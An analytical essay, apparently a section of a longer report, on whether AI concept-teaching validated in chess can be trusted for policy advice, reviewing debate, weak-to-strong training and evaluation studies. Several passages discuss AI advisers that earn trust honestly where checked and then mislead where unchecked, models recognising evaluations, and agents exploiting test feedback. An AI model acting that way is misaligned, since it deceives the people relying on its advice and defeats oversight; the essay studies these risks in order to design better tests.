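*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) included a small test of transfer in people. Participants read AI debates about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Some then answered the debated question again, while others answered a different question on the same topic. For example, after a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the second group had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

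| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same question as the debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Same question, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

People improved significantly on the debated question (p = .028). On the different question, their accuracy after the debate was not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing (interval 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit transfers, because people were about equally accurate on both kinds of question afterward. But the interval for the difference runs from −15 to 13 points, which is consistent with both full transfer and none.

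Even the result for the debated question is weaker than it looks. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which gives an interval of about 47% to 68% for their final accuracy. Debate seems to have corrected some false beliefs, but people's final answers may not have been much more accurate than a coin toss.

The same study found that debate helped some AI judges and harmed others. Among judges given no prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A method that works for one judge may therefore fail for another on the same questions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) similarly notes that some researchers have found that the benefits of people working with AI depend heavily on the task.

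### Training methods tried on a second subject

Researchers have also tried methods of weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model's answers train a stronger one, on more than one subject. They measure the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(trained model − weak model) / (best achievable − weak model)

The "best achievable" score is that of the same strong model trained on the right answers. If the weak model scores 60%, the trained model 75% and the best achievable is 80%, the method recovers 0.75 of the gap between 60% and 80%. EleutherAI, a research group, tried several variants of the method and saw possible signs of consistent improvement in only one.

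In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods on a task of predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. The best method recovered 0.97 of the gap, compared with 0.23 for methods that two of the researchers had tuned for a week. The researchers then tried the agents' two leading ideas on mathematics and programming, changing only the settings. The better one recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much worse on programming.

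The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on a larger Anthropic model, using the company's own training system. The gain was half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they failed to adapt the method properly, but they also say the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the original data and models.

The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see their scores, so this was not a withheld-answer test. They also found shortcuts, such as noticing that the most common answer to a math problem is often right. Repeated feedback from one test can greatly improve scores on that test without producing real skill at the task.

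In August 2026 Anthropic reported better transfer in another project. AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These tests still measured similar faults, so they differed less from the original tests than programming differs from chat replies.

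### How far apart the questions were

| Record | Starting questions | New questions | Did success carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess lessons | Chess | School mathematics | Little or not at all in the better experiments |
| Cooke's method | Some questions in a field | Others in the same field | Usually, at some cost in statistical accuracy |
| Tetlock and colleagues | Shorter forecasts on a topic | Forecasts up to 25 years ahead | Partly, depending on the topic |
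| Debate, 2024 | Reading with a hidden article | Mathematics, logic, science, images | Hardly, compared with the judge alone |
| Carro and colleagues | A debated claim | Another claim on the same topic | Unclear |
| Wen and colleagues | Chat replies | Mathematics and programming | Fully for one idea on mathematics, less well or not at all on programming |

Success carried over most reliably in Cooke's method, where the same experts answered similar questions in the same field. It became less reliable when the subject, the judge or the time span changed. Distance between subjects only partly explains this, since one training method transferred easily from chat replies to mathematics but less well to programming. That method's success depended on whether the strong model already had an ability the method could use, which nobody could have known from the subjects' names.

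Moving from chess to a banking reform changes the subject, the learners, the concepts and the time span at once. It also removes the answer key, whereas the answers in all of these records eventually became available. Even Tetlock's forecasters eventually found out whether a country had acquired nuclear weapons.

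## When a result in chess supports trust in strategy and policy advice

Suppose a good chess experiment, with enough players and a self-learning control, finds that a teaching process works. How far a finance ministry should rely on that process depends on which of its steps need features of chess that policy lacks. Finding a concept, selecting it, teaching it and scoring the learners rely on different features of the game, and policy shares only some of them.

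### What chess and policy share

The learners in both cases are people with the same limits on memory. In the circuit trial, long machine-written lessons taught people no more than practice did, and officials would probably not remember such lessons any better. Chess is therefore a reasonable place to test how many examples people need, how long a lesson can be, and how much of it they remember a month later.

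The teaching format can also be the same. A teacher can show officials two bank reforms side by side, state a rule in one sentence, and ask them about a third, much as she would with chess positions.

People also fall back on old rules in both chess and policy. A grandmaster who has made natural developing moves since childhood will tend to make another when short of time. An official who has always judged a deposit guarantee by its size may do so again in a busy week, even after a good lesson about which banks remain uncovered. Researchers can measure this in chess by retesting players under time pressure. They can also measure the opposite mistake of continuing to use a new strategy in a setting that does not suit it, which Callaway and colleagues observed.

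All three similarities concern teaching, so a good result in chess is fairly strong evidence that people can learn an idea of a certain complexity from a certain kind of lesson. It is weaker evidence that the process would pick true and useful ideas in another domain.

### What policy lacks

The main differences affect the other parts of the process more.

| What chess has | What a banking reform has instead | Parts affected most |
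|---|---|---|
| A clear goal | Several goals, such as stability and low cost, with no fixed exchange rate | Finding, scoring |
| Fast feedback | Results after years, from one attempt | Finding, scoring, teaching by correction |
| Stable rules | Depositors and banks that change their behaviour | Finding, scoring |
| Agreed values | Disputes about whose losses matter | Selecting, scoring |
| A teacher with nothing to gain | An adviser that may have learned to win approval, or may have aims of its own | Selecting, teaching |

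A clear goal matters early because the AlphaZero method finds concepts by looking for what separates a better line of play from a worse one. If an adviser's plan improves stability but costs more than the alternative, comparing the two could produce different concepts depending on how much weight each goal gets.

Held-out cases are informative when the rules are stable. A new chess position follows the same rules as the positions in the lesson, but a bank run in which people queue outside branches may be a poor guide to one in which they move money by phone. Teaching a lesson can also change the facts it describes. If many governments learn that depositors watch which banks remain uncovered, uncovered banks may start buying private insurance and advertising it, and the lesson will become less accurate.

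Chess provides feedback on explanations as well as moves. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) evaluates chess commentary written by language models, sending every claim that a computer can decide to an engine or a program that reads the board. If a lesson depends on a knight being undefended, for instance, a program can check that. A simple language-model judge without these checks gave near-perfect scores for relevance and completeness, so its ratings are nearly useless for telling good commentary from bad. A ministry assessing strategy or policy advice would usually have only that kind of judge.

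In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith compares fields by the feedback available in them. In some, a single number measures progress. In sciences such as physics and biology, experiments and mathematics expose many mistakes even without such a number. In philosophy, futurism and some political debates, people think and argue but have to judge the work without seeing the answer first. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record of evaluating this last kind of work, because disagreements about it are common and persistent.

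The comparison is useful because it depends on the available checks rather than on the subject. A government that tries two versions of deposit insurance in different regions can test one claim about depositors in a way that is closer to ordinary science. Other parts of the same plan may still rest on argument alone, so the ministry may have good reason to trust a taught concept for one decision but not for the next.

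### How much one success should change the odds

A calculation can show how much a chess result supports trust in strategy and policy advice. It divides teaching processes into those that are sound everywhere, those that are sound only where people can check the answers, and those that are unsound. The starting probabilities below are illustrative, as are the chances that each kind would pass a test in chess.

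Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of passing and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(kind | pass) = P(kind) × P(pass | kind) / P(pass)

| | Sound everywhere | Sound only where checked | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Chance of passing in chess | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| After one pass | 0.466 | 0.466 | 0.069 |
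| After two passes | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.008 |

The products add up to 0.58, so one pass raises the probability of "sound everywhere" from 0.3 to 0.27 / 0.58, or about 0.47. This useful gain comes entirely from making "unsound" less likely. The two kinds of sound process started equally likely and do equally well in chess, so they stay equally likely after any number of passes, and the probability of "sound everywhere" cannot rise above 0.5.

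The highest probability that chess results can justify for "sound everywhere" depends on the starting probabilities. Someone who starts with 0.5 for "sound everywhere" and 0.1 for "sound only where checked" can reach at most 0.83 through chess alone. If those two numbers are reversed, the limit is 0.17. Two people who disagree about how similar chess is to policy can therefore accept every chess experiment and still disagree about whether the method is sound for the ministry.

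A failure would be more informative than a success. If the process failed its first test in chess, the probability of "sound everywhere" would fall from 0.3 to 0.07. A ministry would probably have little reason to use a teaching process that cannot teach chess, where conditions are so favourable.

The calculation also assumes that an unsound process would rarely pass the test. The grandmaster study had no comparison group, so scores might have risen through practice or changed expectations even if the lessons were useless. If an unsound process would pass such a test half the time, one pass raises the probability that the process is sound everywhere to only about 0.36.

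Repeated studies can share the same flaw. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in AI safety research. Ten papers that rely on one doubtful assumption can all be wrong together, so they are not ten separate reasons to think a system is safe. The same would be true of ten chess studies that only test players an hour after the lesson. If an unsound process passed once because of the test's design, it would probably pass the same kind of test again, and the second success would add almost no evidence that the process is sound.

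To get past the ceiling, researchers need a test that a process would often fail if it were sound only where checked. Suppose a process has passed once in chess and then takes a test with a 50% pass rate for processes that are sound only where checked, with the other two rates unchanged. A pass raises the probability of "sound everywhere" to about 0.64, higher than any number of chess results could. A failure lowers it to about 0.14.

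Researchers cannot get those pass rates from chess results. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers cannot directly measure how well success carries over to a task if they cannot evaluate performance on that task. They suggest either understanding generalisation well enough to predict it or getting better at evaluating the real task. For concept teaching, a practical start is to remove the advantages of chess from the test one at a time, beginning with its checkable answers.

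### Hiding the answers in chess

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search values, moves and games to find and select their concepts. A ministry has nothing like these for its plans, so it would have to use a different process, and the published chess result provides little evidence about that process.

This objection is right about the grandmaster study. But researchers can take the process that a ministry would use and run it in chess as a withheld-answer test:

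1. The researchers write down the whole process, including the rules for dropping a concept, and commit to following it.
2. An outsider takes away all search values, engine grades and game results.
3. The researchers collect an AI adviser's recommendations in a few hundred positions, along with the alternatives it rejected. They look for ideas that separate the two.
4. They select the ideas to teach using only what a ministry would have, such as how consistently the adviser applies an idea and whether experienced people find it credible.
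5. They teach each idea to players chosen at random, while a self-learning control studies the same positions alone.
6. All the players answer held-out cases and state their confidence. The researchers also record how likely they think it is that each idea is sound.
7. The outsider then uses an engine to grade the answers.

For example, suppose the researchers approve 20 concepts in this way, and the engine grades show that 12 improved players' moves, five made no difference and three made the moves worse. Another team, which could use engine grades to select its concepts, approves 20 and finds that 18 helped. The ministry should base its expectations on 12 out of 20, because it will have no such grades. That figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%.

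The test would also show whether the researchers' confidence matches their accuracy. If they called all 20 concepts "90% likely to be sound" and far fewer than 18 were, they were overconfident in the same way as the participants in the sandwiching experiment. Planting a few false concepts among the real ones would reveal how many false ones they approve. Carlsmith suggests a similar test for philosophy, in which researchers add subtle errors to arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them.

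Answers can leak even if nobody uses a chess engine. The researchers may know a lot about chess, and a language model may have been trained on engine analysis of the test positions. A newly invented variant of chess would reduce both problems. For scientific subjects, Carlsmith proposes using results newer than the AI's training data. For instance, physicists who know little string theory could try to reproduce recent results in that field with help from an AI capable of the work.

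The researchers also can't keep adjusting the process until it passes the same test. Once they have seen the grades, they need new positions to test the next version. Otherwise, they will repeat the mistake of the agents that improved their training methods through repeated feedback from one test.

Even if game results are hidden from the researchers, AlphaZero was still trained on them. A stricter experiment would use an adviser trained only on what people have written about chess, without engine evaluations or game results. Its lessons would probably be worse, but its errors would be closer to those a ministry should expect from an AI adviser. The researchers would also learn whether they can detect such errors without an engine.

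### A teacher that people can check only sometimes

An AI adviser might also teach honestly in chess, where an engine can expose a false lesson, but mislead people about policy, where no such check exists. Hiding the chess answers from the researchers would not prevent this if the adviser could work out that the answers exist.

This matters most when the adviser teaches through conversation. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Been Kim and four colleagues propose that a language model should gradually work out what a person knows and use this to teach her over many turns. If a chess player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, the model could start with positional play, set puzzles and answer questions. A good human teacher does the same, and such lessons may well work better than the fixed set of positions the grandmasters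 saw.

Adapting the lesson makes testing harder because the learner's replies help determine what the model teaches next, so two people can go through the same process and receive different lessons. The proposal depends even more on the model cooperating. Been Kim and colleagues concede that their method may not be the right tool if a model is deliberately and successfully deceptive, and that inspecting a model's internal workings may suit high-stakes safety work better.

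When nobody can look up the right answer about a machine's concept, one suggestion is to measure whether the learner gets better at the final task, for instance whether a chess player's rating rises. In policy, the final task often can't be scored in time. A ministry could then neither check the concept against a known answer nor measure whether learning it helped, so a misleading lesson could go unnoticed.

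*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show why an adviser with a good record may still be misleading. A player opens two of many doors. One door hides a large prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. An adviser who knows what is behind every door suggests one before each choice. A helpful adviser suggests the door with the large prize first. A misleading adviser has no reason to reveal that door, so a player who finds the large prize can trust the next suggestion.

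In a second version, one door hides a trap that goes off only if the player opens it second. The trap takes away far more points than the large prize adds, for example 1,000 against 100, so a misleading adviser gains by sending the player to the prize first to earn her trust, then to the trap. Both kinds of adviser now start with the same good suggestion, so if the player thought there was a 40% chance that her adviser was misleading, she should still think so after winning the prize.

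Chess could be the first door and an important policy decision the second. A misleading adviser would then pass in chess as easily as a helpful one, so by the earlier calculation, the pass would not help tell them apart.

Miller and colleagues propose studying this with real chess advisers. The misleading advisers would have to recommend moves that look good and fail only several moves later, which requires knowing how people think about chess as well as how to play it. The helpful advisers would find it hard to convince the player, because the best move often looks strange and a misleading adviser can copy anything they say. A helpful adviser might therefore do better to suggest a slightly weaker move that the player can understand.

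In one version, the player chooses a move alone, then hears the advice and either keeps her move or switches to a suggested one. This shows whether the advice influences her choice. Researchers could also vary the proportion of helpful advisers to find the point below which players should ignore all advice. A threshold of 40% would be worse than one of 20%, because more of the advisers would have to be helpful for the advice to be worth using.

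The proposal concerns advice about moves, but researchers could extend it to concepts. A misleading teacher could present a rule for giving up a rook that works in all 12 example positions but fails in most others. The experiment would measure how often learners notice the problem before they see any engine grades, and whether choosing their own examples helps them notice it.

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), when people played the adviser in the consultancy experiments, many of the judges' mistakes came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. A teacher who picks the examples has plenty of opportunity to do the same.

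It is uncertain how much current systems would change their behaviour in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier language models can often recognise when they are being evaluated, and OpenAI says this ability grows with each generation of models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The study that Infobae describes found that six models did worse in a safety test than in comparable real use. A chess result could therefore make a system look better or worse than it would be in real use.

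Even without hidden aims, an AI adviser can teach badly where people can't check its lessons. Bowkis and colleagues note that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. An adviser trained on officials' ratings of its teaching could become very good at giving lessons that officials like, even if the lessons don't work. In chess, the engine would expose those lessons.

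More chess tests cannot solve this problem, so the ministry needs separate evidence about the teacher. Carlsmith compares the situation to a detective who believes a suspect's detailed alibi partly because the suspect does not seem clever enough to invent it. The same details would prove much less if the suspect were much more capable. He thinks studying how AI systems behave across many situations can help predict their behavior in new ones, but not if a system is systematically manipulating that evidence. Tools that reveal what a system is trying to do could help, if researchers can make them reliable.

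Been Kim and colleagues suggest one such check, in which researchers would alter a model's internal components while talking to it and have it explain the effects. A deceptive model would need a false explanation consistent with the changes the researchers chose. This is only a proposal, and a capable model might still produce such an explanation. The AlphaZero method avoids part of the problem by taking concepts from the network's activations rather than relying on the model's own explanations.

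### Facts and values

People may reject a plan even when the teacher is honest and its facts are correct, because they want different things. In chess, both players accept what counts as a win. Ministers, however, may agree that insuring large banks first would prevent a run and still disagree about whether to do it. No engine could grade that disagreement, so success in chess doesn't show that a process can settle one like it.

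Chess results can at most support trust in an AI system's teaching of factual concepts, which are ideas about what causes what or what tends to happen next. One example is "Depositors watch which banks remain uncovered more closely than they watch the size of the guarantee", which is either roughly true or not, even if nobody can find out before the reform. "The government should protect small savers first" is a value judgment, and the ministry should not accept it just because the system's chess lessons were good.

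Many useful ideas combine facts with value judgments. If an adviser teaches officials to recognise "reckless" banks, the lesson includes facts about lending and a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Officials could ask the adviser to separate these, for instance by teaching them to predict which banks will lose more than a tenth of their deposits in a crisis and letting ministers decide which banks are reckless. This would make the lesson less elegant but easier to test.

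A set of true factual concepts can still favour one side. Suppose an adviser teaches officials five ways a bank failure spreads to other banks and none of the ways a guarantee encourages careless lending. The officials would become more sympathetic to guarantees even if every lesson were accurate. The selection of concepts therefore needs its own safeguard. Ministers who disagree about the reform could each request lessons on the facts they consider important, and all officials could study the full set.

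Researchers could test part of this in chess by giving the adviser a different goal from the learner's. Miller and colleagues mention an adviser whose only aim is to get the opponent's queen captured. Pursuing that aim sometimes helps the learner and sometimes makes her lose the game. Researchers could teach her the adviser's ideas about trapping queens, then check whether she uses them when they help her win and ignores them when they don't. This would be a good test of whether people can learn facts from an adviser without adopting its priorities, although the goal of winning at chess is much clearer than most political values.

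### Tests between chess and policy

Carlsmith gives an example of approaching an uncheckable task in stages. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an AI system on level 1 and see whether it does well at level 2, which is some evidence about level 3. Past policy cases, forecasts and strategy simulations could serve as level 2 for concept teaching, because each shares some features with policy that chess lacks.

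| Test | Differences it removes | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Past policy cases | Stable rules and a single clear goal | Teaching without knowledge of the outcome, and options nobody tried |
| Forecasts that resolve later | Fast feedback and stable rules | Rejected options, effects decades away, disputes about values |
| Strategy simulations | Fast feedback and a single clear goal, if the designers choose | Whether the simulated world resembles the real one |

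Past cases come closest to the ministry's subject. Researchers could collect 40 deposit-insurance reforms, use 20 for lessons, and ask officials to predict what happened after the other 20. The cases would include changing technology, awkward politics and several goals at once. But 20 test cases are very few, and testing more officials would not make up for that, because they would all be predicting the same 20 outcomes.

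The AI adviser was probably also trained on accounts of how those reforms turned out. It could teach a rule that fits the known results and present it as a general lesson. Researchers could train a separate system on material written before the reforms, but Carlsmith notes that training runs of this kind would be much more expensive. Officials may also remember the better-known cases. Changing the names of countries would help a little, but an expert can recognise a famous bank run without the names.

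A past outcome doesn't show what would have happened under a different strategy or policy. Historians can give their opinion, but expert consensus is a weaker answer key than an observed result. Bowkis and colleagues mention that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium through which light travels. If researchers in 1880 had graded lessons by what leading physicists believed, a lesson about the aether would have passed.

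Forecasts avoid the problem of leaked outcomes because nobody knows the answers during the lesson. Suppose ten countries will introduce deposit insurance next year. Researchers teach the concept to some officials, let others study the same information alone, and ask everyone how much money will leave small banks in the first three months. This is a withheld-answer test in the ministry's own field. Once the results arrive, researchers can use them to judge which officials and which concepts deserve more weight, much as Cooke's calibration questions are used to weight experts.

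The forecasts could be checked only against what happened under the policy each country chose. If a government insures its small banks first, nobody learns how depositors would have reacted to the opposite order, and an adviser's plan may depend on that reaction. Researchers would also have to use questions that can be answered within months or a few years. A concept that helps predict withdrawals in the first three months may be useless for predicting how banks lend ten years later.

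Simulations can supply the missing comparisons. Researchers can save a simulated economy at the moment of decision, run it a thousand times under each policy and count the bank runs. Gooen's proposal to move from chess to a simplified form of the game Civilization would bring tests closer to this. Carlsmith suggests simulating a whole civilisation, which could provide right answers for toy versions of policy debates. The designers could delay feedback, change the rules halfway through or give the players conflicting goals. They could also include a misleading teacher without putting real savers at risk.

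But the designers also decide what is true in the simulation. A lesson that depositors watch which banks remain uncovered will pass if the designers programmed them to do that, and fail if they programmed them to watch the size of the guarantee. Neither result is evidence about real depositors. Simulations are therefore best for testing whether the process can find and teach a concept that is true in the simulated world when feedback is slow or the rules are changing. Forecasts are better for testing whether a particular concept is true in the real world.

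Combining these tests helps because they have different weaknesses. In the earlier calculation, a process that is sound only where checked passed the more demanding test half the time. Suppose half of such processes depend on fast feedback and pass a forecasting test only 10% of the time. The other half depend on stable rules, a dependence that short-range forecasts do not expose, and pass 90% of the time. After one success in chess and one in forecasting, the probability of "sound everywhere" is 0.64, as before. A second success in forecasting raises it only to 0.66, and further forecasting successes cannot raise it above 0.67.

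The second test could instead be a simulation with changing rules. If it catches the processes that forecasting missed and passes those that forecasting caught, a success raises the probability to about 0.90. This is too optimistic for a real ministry, because it assumes that the two tests together would catch almost every process that is sound only where checked. A teacher that behaves well whenever it expects to be checked could pass both.
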